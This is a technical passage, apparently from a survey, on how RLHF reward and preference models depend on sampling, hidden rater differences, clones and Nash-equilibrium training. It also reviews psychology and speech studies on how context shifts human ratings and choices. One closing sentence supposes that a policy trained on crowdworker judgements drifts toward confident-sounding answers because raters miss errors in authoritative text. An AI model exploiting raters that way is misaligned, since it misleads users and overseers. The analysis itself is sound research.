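Together with the earlier result for well-specified data, this shows that with fixed raters and unlimited data, every sampling distribution that includes all the responses gives the same score gaps if and only if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

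Both results assume that the developer draws the two responses in a pair independently from one distribution. Pukdee and colleagues cover any method of choosing pairs. They show that the Bradley–Terry loss equals

$$L(r)=C+\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y\succ y')\,\big\|\,\hat P(y\succ y')\big)\Big],$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the scores. The divergence here is between two biased coins, one with the raters' probability and one with the fitted probability. The average weights each pair by how often raters compare it. The best fit is thus the closest that any set of scores can get to the raters' choices, with closeness measured mostly on the common pairs. Statisticians call such a closest point a projection.

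With equal shares, each pair in the example makes up a third of the comparisons between different answers. When C's share is 10%, A against B makes up 69% of them and the other two pairs make up 15% each. The fit then matches the raters' preferences more closely on A against B and less closely on both pairs with C.

Choosing pairs deliberately can have a larger effect than changing the shares. Suppose the developer wants to measure progress and compares A and B only with an old baseline answer, C. Scores of 0.41 for A, 2.20 for B and 0 for C reproduce both choice probabilities exactly. B scores 1.79 higher than A, although raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, and the developer can't detect the problem from the data. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies the worst case of this kind. It defines distortion as the ratio of users' average benefit under the best available policy to their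 average benefit under the policy a method produces. For RLHF, this ratio has no upper limit if the developer doesn't draw the comparison pairs independently.

Pukdee and colleagues also checked the projection result in a simulation. They took choice probabilities that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and perturbed them so that no scores could reproduce them, while keeping the closest scores the same. They trained reward models on both versions. With 131,072 comparisons, the typical error relative to the closest scores was 0.07 for the perturbed data and 0.10 for the original, but the average error in the choice probabilities was 6.6 percentage points for the perturbed data and 2.8 for the original. More data brought the network closer to the projection but didn't remove the misfit. Because the perturbation was designed to leave the projection unchanged, the simulation doesn't test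 how far the projection would move if the samples changed.

### Hidden differences among raters

Each rater in the three-response example is consistent, but the reward model fits poorly because it has to describe three groups of raters with one set of scores. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such differences between raters *hidden context*, a term that covers anything that affects the choice but isn't an input to the reward model. It could be the rater's identity, the day of the week, or the criterion the rater was using. The criterion varies in Anthropic's public preference data, for example, which combines comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness.

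Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context and uniformly sampled pairs, the fitted reward ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. In the example, A gets two points from 60% of raters and none from the rest, an average of 1.2. B averages 1.3 and C averages 0.5, so B gets the highest reward. The mean-win-rate result extends this to unequal sampling, where beating an often sampled response earns more points than beating a rarely sampled one.

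A beats each rival head to head, which makes it the Condorcet winner, but 40% of raters rank it last and none rank B last. Voting theorists have long disagreed about whether winning head to head or avoiding last place should count for more, so we cannot conclude that B's lead is an error that better sampling would correct. A developer who fits a reward to samples from the current policy unintentionally chooses between these criteria, and may choose differently in the next round.

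Borda count also ignores how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training makes the assistant mention the grant less often, which slightly helps most users but badly harms a few.

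Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that even with two raters, two responses and unlimited anonymous comparisons, no algorithm can always recover the average of the raters' rewards. Suppose the pooled raters prefer the first response 60% of the time. Both raters might have a reward gap of 0.41 between the responses, so the average gap is also 0.41. But one rater could instead prefer the first response 99.9% of the time and the other 20.1% of the time, giving gaps of 6.9 and −1.4 and an average of 2.8. The pooled comparisons look the same in both cases, so they don't determine the average reward gap even when the samples never change.

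### Near-duplicates and the choice of opponents

A policy can change the sampling distribution just by rewording its responses. If it produces two near-identical versions of A, two of B and one of C equally often, C makes up 20% of the samples and A ranks first, whereas B ranks first if there is only one version of each.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the usual fit, with a small penalty on squared scores, isn't robust to such clones. Adding one near-copy of an existing response can change the rewards substantially, however similar the copy is. They illustrate this with descriptions of Paris written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which also played three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original data gave romance the highest average score. After they added near-copies of some descriptions, art scored highest. They caution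 that the example doesn't show how common clones are in practice, and that ordinary answers to this prompt might not divide so sharply by topic.

Their remedy is to weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other sampled response. Two near-copies then split one weight. In the Paris test, the average scores for the three topics barely changed when they added clones. In effect, the method replaces the policy's distribution with one the developer fixes in advance by choosing a similarity measure and a set of possible responses. This corrects for how often the policy produces a response, but it can't fully correct for a response the policy has stopped producing. If C disappears from the samples, its weight passes to the remaining responses most similar to it, and the fit no longer includes raters' opinions of C.

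The damage also depends on the structure of the preferences. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a training method that uses each response's mean win rate as its reward instead of a Bradley–Terry score. A Bradley–Terry fit also ranks responses by mean win rate, so the paper's results about rankings apply to it too.

They prove that no fixed sampling distribution ranks the Condorcet winner first for every possible set of preferences. But for any particular set that has a Condorcet winner, some distribution does, and it can be a natural one that favours the better responses. In the three-response example, any distribution with less than 25% on C ranks the winner first. They also construct preferences with a clear order from best to worst for which a suitable choice of samples can put the best response in any position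 except last.

Changing the weighting of opponents cannot reverse the ranking if preferences are *strongly transitive*. This means that whenever raters prefer A to B and B to C, their preference for A over C is at least as strong as each of the other two. A then does at least as well as B against every opponent. The three-response example fails this condition because raters prefer B to C 90% of the time but A to C only 60% of the time. Strong transitivity is a weaker assumption than the Bradley–Terry model because it fixes the ranking but not the size of the gaps between responses. In the earlier example where all three preferences were 90%, A therefore stayed ahead of B, but its lead varied with the samples.

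A method that drops the Bradley–Terry assumption can still depend on the samples. IPO's reward gaps, for example, depend on the sampling distribution even when the Bradley–Terry model holds, because they are based on mean win rates, which depend on the opponents.

With circular preferences, repeated training may never settle. Chen and colleagues consider three responses where raters prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each with probability $\tfrac12+a$. The balanced policy, which produces each a third of the time, is a resting point. It is unstable if

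$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\,\beta^2}>1,$$

where $\lambda$ is the fraction of samples that come from the latest policy, $\alpha$ measures how closely the reference policy follows the latest policy, and $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. (They write the formula with the inverse of $\beta$.) For preferences of 80%, a fixed reference policy and samples only from the latest policy, the instability sets in when $\beta$ is below about 0.17. If the developer resets the reference to the latest policy in every round, it sets in at any $\beta$. A policy that starts near the balanced one then oscillates around it without converging, although the raters never change.

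### Modelling pairs instead of scores

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proposes replacing scores for individual responses with a *preference model*, a network that reads the prompt and both responses and outputs the probability that a rater prefers the first. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the best output for each pair is the share of raters who prefer the first response. The network can match this share for every pair at once, so how often raters see each pair doesn't affect the result.

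A preference model has no highest-scoring response, so training needs a different objective. The paper looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a rater prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. This describes a game between two policies, and its solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by switching. Because the game is symmetric, no policy beats $\pi^*$ more than half the time.

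In the three-response example, the solution is to always answer A, whatever samples the developer used. If preferences are instead circular, with each answer beating the next 80% of the time, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time, because any other mixture loses to one of the three answers more often than it wins. The target is then a distribution over answers, which a ranking can't represent.

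A penalised version of the method reduces each player's payoff by $\tau$ times that player's divergence from a reference policy. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves that this version has exactly one equilibrium. With $\tau=0.1$ and a reference policy that gives A, B and C equal shares, the equilibrium policy produces A 63% of the time, B 30% and C 7%. The paper's algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches the equilibrium in small steps. Each step blends the current policy with the reference policy, then raises the probability of responses that beat the blend. When the preference model is exact and the policy can take any form, the divergence from the equilibrium after $T$ steps is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$.

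The equilibrium can also be less sensitive than a reward-maximising policy to changes in who the raters are. In one of the paper's examples, three groups of nearly equal size have preferences that are circular when combined. The highest-scoring response is $y_1$ if one group makes up slightly less than a third of raters and $y_2$ if it makes up slightly more, so a policy that simply maximises the reward switches completely from one to the other. At equilibrium, moving that group from one percentage point below a third to one point above changes each response's share by at most two points. The contrast is weaker in practice, because a penalty for leaving the reference policy would also make the reward-maximising policy change more gradually.

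However, switching to the equilibrium changes the goal as well as the way of estimating it. The equilibrium and the reward-maximizing policy can differ even when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Suppose three responses have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and the policy must produce the first exactly twice as often as the second. It can mix the first two in that ratio, for an average reward of 0.73, or always give the third, for a reward of 0.69. The mixture has the higher average, but raters prefer the third response to it 50.5% of the time. The two measures disagree because the mixture's occasional high-scoring answer counts for more in an average score than in a count of wins.

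The experiments offer little evidence that equilibrium training produces better policies. On summaries of Reddit posts, Google's PaLM 2 preferred the best-performing Nash-MD policy to the paper's RLHF policy 60% of the time. The paper warns that the comparison isn't fair, since the two policies were trained against different learned models, and it doesn't claim either method is superior.

### Keeping a preference model across rounds

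According to *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, a developer using RLHF has to relearn the reward model from scratch when the policy changes, but can keep a preference model and update it with new data. This argument holds for pairs that raters have already compared many times. If 60% of raters prefer A to B in round one and the raters stay the same, 60% is still the correct figure in round five.

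However, the proof covers only responses that the sampling policies can produce, and the paper acknowledges that with finite data or an approximate model, the learned preferences may still depend on where the data came from. A later policy produces responses that earlier policies almost never produced, and a preference model must extrapolate to them just as a reward model must.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a chain of comparisons determines the reward difference between any two responses in the chain, so a developer needs to learn only 99 differences for 100 responses. A general preference model has 4,950 separate probabilities to learn, one for each pair. Under this model, if raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, those figures don't determine how often they prefer A to C. A neural network will estimate the missing probabilities from similar pairs, but its accuracy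 depends on which similar pairs the data contained.

Ye and colleagues also train towards an equilibrium, but are more doubtful that old comparisons suffice. They describe preference models as accurate only "locally", on responses like those in the training data. For a fixed dataset of $n$ comparisons, they bound the shortfall of the learned policy by a multiple of $\sqrt{\mathcal C/n}$. The coverage coefficient $\mathcal C$ is large if the equilibrium policy or its opponents produce pairs that are rare in the data.

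They expect it to be enormous for real language models, so they also develop an online version of their method, which collects new comparisons during training. They measured an average divergence of 456 between two of Google's instruction-tuned Gemma models, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters. In Bai and colleagues' training runs, the average ratio between a response's probability under the new policy and under the initial one exceeded $e^{25}$, about 70 billion.

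A narrower version of the claim holds. A developer can keep the old comparisons and train a flexible preference model on the pooled data, which avoids the compromise between rounds that comes with fitting a reward model. The preference model still needs new comparisons as the policy changes. It also doesn't help if the raters themselves change, because it would average their old and new choices like any other model.

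### How large the misfit is

Defenders of reward models can reply that no statistical model is exactly true, and that a small misfit moves the reward only a little. Mathematically, this is correct. Suppose some set of scores comes within $\varepsilon$ of every choice probability. Because the best fit must reproduce each response's mean win rate, its gaps can differ from the gaps in that set by at most

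$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{s},$$

where $s$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the range of gaps involved. To derive this, take the response whose fitted score is highest relative to that set and the one whose score is lowest, and add up their mean-win-rate conditions. The sampling distribution drops out of the sum, so the bound holds for all of them. If all the probabilities lie between 20% and 80%, $s$ is 0.16, and a misfit of 2 percentage points moves a gap by at most 0.25. Lopsided preferences have a smaller slope and a looser bound.

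By this standard, the three-response example is extreme. Any scores for A, B and C leave at least one of the three probabilities off by about 14 percentage points.

A much smaller misfit can still change which response scores highest when two are nearly tied. Suppose raters prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 85% and B to C 88%. A Bradley–Terry model can match all three figures to within 1.4 percentage points. If all three pairs are sampled equally, B scores 0.016 higher than A, but if raters compare only A and B, A scores 0.04 higher. With $\beta=1$ this reversal hardly affects the policy. With $\beta=0.01$ and a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability, the optimal policy goes from producing B five times as often as A to producing A 55 times as often as B. Bai and colleagues used an even smaller coefficient, although a real training run stops well short of the optimum. The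 reply is therefore strongest for developers who heavily penalise departures from the reference policy. For those who don't, it matters whether the near-tied answers are equally acceptable or differ in some way that users would notice.

The size of the misfit for human raters is much less clear. Ye and colleagues cite the roughly 70% accuracy of typical reward models as a sign that the Bradley–Terry model fits human preferences poorly. But even if raters followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, a perfect reward model would do little better if most reward gaps were about 1, because raters would still choose the lower-reward response 27% of the time.

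Their comparison of the two kinds of model is more informative. They trained a reward model and a preference model from the same starting network on the same data, then tested both on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known better answers. They did this for two starting networks:

| Test category | Gemma-2B: reward model | Gemma-2B: preference model | Llama3-8B: reward model | Llama3-8B: preference model |
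|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.0% | 96.0% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Hard chat | 40.8% | 40.5% | 65.0% | 65.2% |
| Safety | 81.2% | 82.8% | 87.7% | 89.5% |
| Reasoning | 74.2% | 80.7% | 87.8% | 94.8% |

The preference model gains about 7 points on reasoning and less than 2 elsewhere. Circular or divided preferences probably do not explain the gain, because the reasoning category consists of mathematics and code, where one answer is usually right. A network given both solutions can compare them at the step where they differ, which is probably easier than grading each one alone. On chat, where tastes differ most, dropping the Bradley–Terry model makes almost no difference. But accuracy counts only which response a model ranks higher, so it misses errors in the probabilities.

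*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* reports win rates that allow another rough check of the Bradley–Terry model. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the RLHF policy won 85% of comparisons against a policy trained only to beat the starting model, and a Nash-MD policy won 84% against the same opponent. From these rates, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that Nash-MD would beat RLHF 47% of the time, but it did so 60% of the time. Using another Nash-MD policy as the common opponent raises the prediction to 56%, so the observed rate is somewhere between 4 and 13 points above the prediction. But the judge was a language model, and the win rates are averages over whole policies, which can violate the Bradley–Terry model even when preferences between individual responses follow it.

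Chen and colleagues built preference tables from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on several qualities, such as helpfulness. For each prompt they took four responses, chose a quality at random for each pair, and converted the difference in scores into a choice probability. This produced 118 circular tables and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. The ratio suggests that cycles are uncommon, but it doesn't measure how often human choices are circular, because no one compared the responses directly and a real rater wouldn't switch criteria at random from pair to pair. The two classes leave out preferences like those in the three-response example, which have a clear order without being strongly transitive.

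Pukdee and colleagues suggest checking how the pairs were produced to judge whether the Bradley–Terry model fits. The model must hold if the winning and losing responses are statistically independent given the prompt, as when a developer takes one response from a good model and one from a bad model and labels the good model's response the winner. They regard strong dependence as a warning sign, for example when someone produced the winner by editing the loser. But dependence alone doesn't prove that the model fails. When raters compare two samples from the same policy, the winner and loser are dependent even if the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, because the loser's quality gives information about the winner.

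Measuring this directly would require many people to compare the same three responses in all three pairings. Estimating each choice probability with a standard error of 3 percentage points takes about 270 raters per pair, or about 800 judgements for one prompt. Ordinary preference data can't provide these estimates because each response usually appears in only one comparison.

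## Experiments on whether people judge differently as quality rises

The mathematical results assume that a rater's choice between two responses doesn't depend on what else the rater has read. This assumption may fail in iterated training, because by round five raters have read many responses better than anything in round one, and people often judge an item against others they have seen recently. Psychologists have studied this effect for decades, mostly with simple stimuli such as patterns of dots. Speech researchers encountered it as synthetic voices improved.

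### Ratings depend on the rest of the set

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed *range-frequency theory* in the 1960s to explain why the same item gets different ratings in different company. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, describes a rating as a weighted average of two proportions: how far up the range of items this one lies, and what share of the items lie below it. For item $i$ in a set of $N$,

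$$J_i = w\,\frac{s_i-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}+(1-w)\,\frac{\text{rank}_i-1}{N-1},$$

where $s_i$ is the item's perceived value, the ranks count up from the lowest item, and $w$ is the weight on the range. $J_i$ runs from 0 at the bottom of the rating scale to 1 at the top.

An experiment by Mellers and Birnbaum (1982), in *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, shows the effect. Undergraduates rated the darkness of 11 dot patterns printed on one sheet. Everyone saw the same six patterns, with 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and 90 dots. The other five had between 14 and 23 dots for some participants (the light set) and between 47 and 77 for the rest (the dark set). If perceived darkness rises by equal steps along the six shared patterns and $w$ is 0.5, the formula puts the 27-dot pattern at 0.55 of the scale in the light set and at 0.30 in the dark set. It also predicts that the rating gap between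 12 and 18 dots is twice the gap between 60 and 90 dots in the light set, and half of it in the dark set. In the actual ratings, the gap between 12 and 18 dots was also the larger of the two in the light set and the smaller in the dark set.

Comparing ratings across groups can even put items in the wrong order. Mellers and Birnbaum asked participants how dark each pattern was relative to the 12-dot pattern. Some participants with the light set gave the 27-dot pattern a higher number than others with the dark set gave the 40-dot pattern. Yet within each group, people judged the 40-dot pattern darker than the 27-dot pattern.

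If the formula fully explained people's ratings, the ratings couldn't show general progress. Suppose every response in week five is better than its counterpart in week one by the same amount. Each response keeps its rank and its position in the range, so its predicted rating doesn't change.

### Better speech, lower scores

Speech researchers usually measure quality with a mean opinion score, the average of listeners' ratings from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, tested what happens to these scores when the weaker systems are removed. They started from an existing test of 187 systems that covered more than a decade of progress and included some recordings of human speech. They kept the best-scoring half, ran a new test on those alone, and continued halving the set until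 11 were left, five of which were human recordings.

The new listeners were all native English speakers, and each took part at only one level. Each time the number of systems halved, the number of samples per system in a session doubled, so each listener heard about the same number of samples.

| Systems in the test | Listeners | Ratings per system | Largest fall from original score | Significant differences among the top 11 |
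|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | 304 | – | 2 |
| 93 | 64 | 128 | 1.05 | 11 |
| 46 | 64 | 256 | 1.11 | 17 |
| 23 | 48 | 384 | 0.89 | 25 |
| 11 | 24 | 384 | 1.28 | 25 |

In the original test, no sample from the top 11 systems received a 1. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s. The system that came last in the new test scored 1.28 points lower than it had in the original. Cooper and Yamagishi call this *range-equalizing bias*, a tendency to use the whole scale whatever the absolute quality of the samples.

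The new listeners were different people and may also have been harsher, but harsher listeners would have marked down every system, and the best ones held their scores or gained up to 0.15 points. Selection could also lower the scores, because a system that made the top 11 partly by luck would tend to do worse on a retest. With 304 original ratings per system, that luck probably accounts for about a tenth of a point, far less than the largest falls.

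The ranking among the top 11 systems changed a lot, with a rank correlation of only 0.31 between the original test and the narrowest one. But only two of the 55 pairs of systems had differed significantly in the original test, and both pairs kept their order. Because the systems that swapped places hadn't differed significantly to begin with, the new ranking isn't good evidence that listeners changed what they valued.

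Listeners stretched the scale only partly. Even those who heard only the top 11 systems chose high ratings much more often than low ones, and Cooper and Yamagishi conclude that listeners keep some sense of absolute quality. Part of this skew may come from the set itself. Five of the 11 systems were human recordings, so a listener who judged each sample purely by its position in the set's quality range would also give many high ratings. But the listeners weren't judging purely by rank, because they would then have used every rating about equally often.

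Cooper and Yamagishi describe an earlier study in which listeners rated three systems from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a speech synthesis competition, together with four modern neural systems. The old systems kept their order, but their scores dropped by a full point. A significant difference between two of them also disappeared, as if the presence of better voices had compressed the old systems' scores toward the bottom of the scale.

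Published scores may show the same effect over a longer period. The speech system Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in its original 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that these tests differed in listeners, sentences and training data, so the decline can't be used to measure the effect. Fixed reference samples don't fully solve the problem either. They cite an experiment in which every listener heard the same reference and anchor samples, and scores still changed with the proportion of good and bad samples in the rest of the test.

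All of these speech experiments varied quality itself, which makes them the closest match to a policy that improves between rounds. But they all collected ratings, whereas RLHF typically collects choices. Cooper and Yamagishi left pairwise tests of their systems to future work.

### Why a stretched scale cancels in a choice

Let $u_k(y)$ be a rater's opinion of response $y$ in round $k$, and let $J_k$ be the function that turns opinions into ratings in that round. Better opinions always get higher ratings, so

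$$J_k(u_k(y))>J_k(u_k(y'))\quad\text{exactly when}\quad u_k(y)>u_k(y').$$

If only $J_k$ changes between rounds, the change is a *rescaling*, and the rater still prefers the same response. For example, a listener might rate two voices 4.3 and 4.5 in a wide test and 2.0 and 3.4 in a narrow one, but would choose the second voice both times.

When raters change how they weigh criteria, $u_k$ changes, and the change doesn't cancel when two responses are compared. Suppose response X scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.5 on style, while Y scores 0.8 on accuracy and 0.9 on style. A rater who gives accuracy a weight of 0.9 and style a weight of 0.1 prefers X, by 0.86 to 0.81. A rater who weights them equally prefers Y, by 0.85 to 0.70. The preference flips when the weight on accuracy falls below 0.8. In a logistic choice model with a sharpness of 10, switching to equal weights reduces the share of raters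 who pick X from 62% to 18%, and the fitted reward gap between the same two responses goes from +0.5 to −1.5.

RLHF also depends on how often raters prefer one response to another, so a stable ranking of responses isn't quite enough. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* points out that a stimulus five times as large as another may look ten times as large in one setting and twice as large in another, which is harmless in tasks such as judging which of two surfaces is brighter. It might matter in RLHF, because raters may pick the better response more consistently if a given difference looks larger once the weak responses are gone. This rise in choice sharpness would widen the reward gaps without reversing any of them.

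Cooper and Yamagishi's narrow tests found extra significant differences, which fit this explanation but also fit another. Listeners may give two good voices a 5 when the scale also has to cover very bad voices, and rate them differently when it doesn't. Listeners choosing directly between the two voices wouldn't have to round them to the same number. Ratings alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

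### When each quality has its own scale

Rescaling cancels out only if it happens after the rater has formed an overall opinion. If raters rescale accuracy and style separately before combining them, the rescaling can reverse a choice.

Suppose a rater scores each response by averaging its accuracy and style, each measured by its position in the current round's range. Response X has accuracy 0.9 and style 0.5, and response Y has accuracy 0.8 and style 0.9. In round one, both qualities range from 0 to 1, so X scores 0.70 and Y scores 0.85. By round five, the policy has become reliably accurate, so accuracy ranges only from 0.75 to 0.95, while style still ranges from 0 to 1. X's accuracy is now three-quarters of the way up its range and Y's is a quarter of the way up, so X scores 0.625 and Y scores 0.575. The rater now prefers X, though they still weight accuracy and style equally.

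Mellers and Birnbaum's other two experiments bear on whether people do this. In one, 80 participants compared the dot patterns in pairs and judged either the difference or the ratio between their darkness levels. Some saw the mostly light set and others the mostly dark one. If the surrounding patterns had changed how dark each pattern seemed, the order of the judged differences should have differed between the groups, as it had for the single ratings, but it didn't. The darkness values that Mellers and Birnbaum inferred from the comparisons were almost identical in the two groups, so they concluded that the set had affected only how people turned impressions into ratings.

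In the last experiment, 157 participants compared the darkness of a dot pattern with the size of a circle. Everyone saw the same circles, but the dot patterns came from one of four sets. This time the inferred darkness values did depend on the set. A pattern of 27 dots counted as darker when most of the other patterns were lighter, and a given difference in darkness counted for more when the patterns covered a narrower range. If a circle's value lay between the 27-dot pattern's values in two sets, the circle would rank above the pattern in one set and below it in the other. The results were similar when participants judged the "total intensity" of a dot pattern and a circle together, which is more like adding up the merits of a single response.

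Mellers and Birnbaum's explanation is that people place each stimulus within its own distribution before combining or comparing across dimensions. Two model responses usually differ in several ways at once, so the circle experiment is probably the better guide to RLHF. But dots have no quality to judge. The participants also gave their judgements on numerical scales, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would have chosen differently.

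Comparisons on a single dimension may also depend on the mix of items people see. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, reports an experiment in which people judged the similarity of colours in sets of three. The distances between colours inferred from these judgements were different when 90% of the colours came from one category than when the categories were evenly split.

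### Choices that follow earlier choices

Consumer research comes closer to a direct test, because it has measured how people choose between the same options after seeing different ones. In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) had students make three background choices and then two target choices. The target options were the same for everyone, but the background choices differed between two groups.

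In one version, people chose between computers that differed in memory and price. An extra kilobyte of memory cost $4 in one set of background choices, 50 cents in the other, and $2 in the target choices. Averaged over the two target choices, 52% of people chose the computer with more memory after the $4 background, compared with 18% after the 50-cent background. Simonson and Tversky accept that this could be sensible, since people might have learned from the background choices what memory normally costs.

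That explanation works less well for their second version, because how much someone wants a book doesn't depend on the terms of an earlier offer. Participants chose between gifts of cash plus coupons for books or CDs, and one randomly chosen participant would receive a gift they had picked. In the background choices, giving up one coupon gained either $15 or $5 in cash, and in the target choices it gained $10. After the $5 background, 73% chose the target gift with more cash, compared with 47% after the $15 background. In Bradley–Terry terms, the average choice shares correspond to a shift in the gap of about 1.1 for the gifts and 1.6 for the computers.

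The majority choice reversed in both versions, so people changed their criterion rather than rescaling it. A single background choice produced an effect of similar size. If RLHF raters behave the same way, a policy that changed how much accuracy it gave up for style would also change how raters weighed accuracy against style in other pairs.

Simonson and Tversky intended to vary only the exchange rate, but in the gift experiment the overall quality of the options varied too. Counting each coupon as $10, every target gift was worth $97, while the background gifts averaged about $80 in one group and $137 in the other. People who had seen the more generous gifts might have chosen differently even if the exchange rates had matched. Simonson and Tversky replicated the effect with both backgrounds on the same side of the target options, which suggests that the exchange rate was at least part of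 the cause. They also cite a 1983 study by Huber and Puto, which found that the exchange rate affected choices but that widening the range of an attribute had no significant effect. The finding about range counts against the range mechanism in the accuracy and style example, although other researchers have found that a given difference matters more when its attribute varies less.

### A third option, and the order of the responses

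People's choices can depend on the other options on the screen as well as on options they saw earlier. Simonson and Tversky showed people five microwave ovens, then asked half of them to choose between an Emerson and a Panasonic, both at 35% off. 43% chose the Panasonic. The other half could also choose a larger Panasonic at only 10% off. In that group, 60% chose the original Panasonic, 27% the Emerson and 13% the larger model. Adding an unattractive option made a similar but better one more popular. The result was only just significant with 60 people per group, but earlier researchers had found the same pattern with other products.

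Trueblood, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, found such effects in simple perceptual decisions too, and argue that explanations specific to shopping are therefore probably incomplete.

Ziegler and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues showed raters more than two responses at once, so the recorded choice between any two may have depended on the others in the group. Those others improve as the policy improves. None of the consumer experiments directly tests the effect of this improvement, because they changed which options were available, not how good the options were in general.

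Choices may even be more sensitive to context than some other measures. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay* reports 22 studies in which context generally swayed choices more than it swayed the prices people put on the same goods. The proposed explanation is that naming a price makes people think of goods outside the set in front of them. So we can't assume comparisons are stable just because changes in how people use a rating scale cancel out in them, though this doesn't make five-point ratings any more reliable.

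Bias from the order in which raters read two responses is easier to deal with. Suppose raters favour the first response as if its reward were 1 higher, and the true gap between the two responses is also 1. Raters then pick the better response 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. If the developer randomises the order, they pick it 69% of the time on average, compared with 73% for raters without this bias. The fitted gap shrinks from 1 to 0.80 but keeps its sign. A constant order bias therefore doesn't move the target between rounds. A bias that grew as responses became harder to tell apart would shrink the gaps further, as a fall in sharpness does.

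### When mistakes become rare

As a policy improves, some faults become rare, and people may change what they count as a fault. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes an experiment by Levari and colleagues (2018) in which people sorted coloured dots into blue and purple. When blue dots became rare, they began to call some purplish dots blue. By analogy, a rater who no longer sees invented facts might begin to treat a slight overstatement as a factual error.

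Other experiments find the opposite. Observers often become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, as *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes in reviewing earlier work. The direction of the shift seems to depend partly on whether people are told after each judgement if they were right. In a large online study of skin lesion images, *How one block of trials influences the next* found that rare targets made people more conservative when they had feedback, and that this effect carried over into the next block of images. Without feedback, the effect disappeared, and a slight shift in the other direction was not statistically significant. A meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found that people's thresholds for reporting a target shifted further when the difference in target frequency was larger.

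People who compare responses normally have no correct answer to check against after each pair, so the results without feedback are more relevant, but they are also weaker. The experiments also asked people to classify items rather than rate them or choose between them. Vision researchers call the threshold for saying yes a "criterion", but a shift in that threshold isn't necessarily a change of criterion in the sense used here. For example, a person asked which of two dots is bluer can give the same answer even if their boundary between blue and purple has moved.

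The threshold for counting something as an error matters if raters reject responses that contain errors. Suppose one answer is lively but slightly overstated, and the other is careful but dull. A rater who doesn't count the overstatement as an error picks the lively answer, but the same rater would pick the careful one if they later came to see the overstatement as an error.

### People who judge language models

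Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether checking for specific errors affects a rater's overall rating. One group of crowdworkers rated model outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Another group checked the same outputs for a list of errors, such as factual mistakes, repetition and poor formatting, before giving an overall rating. For almost every type of error, the second group's overall ratings correlated more strongly with the errors than the first group's did. Hosking and colleagues conclude that the checklist primed the raters to give errors more weight.

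The correlations don't establish this by themselves. In the second group, the same person marked the errors and gave the overall rating, but for the first group, Hosking and colleagues had to compare one set of people's ratings with errors marked by another set. People disagree about what counts as an error, which would be enough to weaken the first group's correlations. A rater's overall opinion can also affect which errors they mark. Hosking and colleagues found that raters reported more factual errors in an output when it answered a different prompt from the one shown, and they suspect that raters form a first impression that affects their more specific judgements.

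The average ratings avoid the problem of who marked the errors. The table compares them for the four models and for the reference texts that came with the datasets:

| Source of the output | Average rating without checklist | Average rating after checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 3.79 | 3.66 |
| MPT 30B | 3.76 | 3.77 |
| Reference texts | 3.62 | 3.50 |
| Command 52B | 3.59 | 3.51 |
| Command 6B | 3.49 | 3.52 |

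Falcon came first without the checklist and MPT came first with it. Raters marked many more outputs from Falcon than from MPT as inconsistent with the request, irrelevant or badly formatted, which would explain the change if the checklist made these errors count for more. But the lead is only 0.03 points in one column and 0.11 in the other, so chance could also explain it. Because both groups judged the same outputs, the experiment doesn't show that better outputs change a rater's criteria. It shows at most that instructions can, and it used ratings rather than pairwise comparisons.

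Another finding in the paper is compatible with a fixed criterion, though it could look like a change in criterion. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks. Crowdworkers marked 7.1% of the cautious answers as containing factual errors, while the researchers marked 12.5%. For the authoritative answers, the figures were 2.2% and 24.6%. Raters are evidently bad at spotting errors in confident text, so a policy trained on their judgements may become more confident over successive rounds. But if raters are just as easily misled in every round, they would make the same choice for the same pair each time, and the target would be fixed, though bad.

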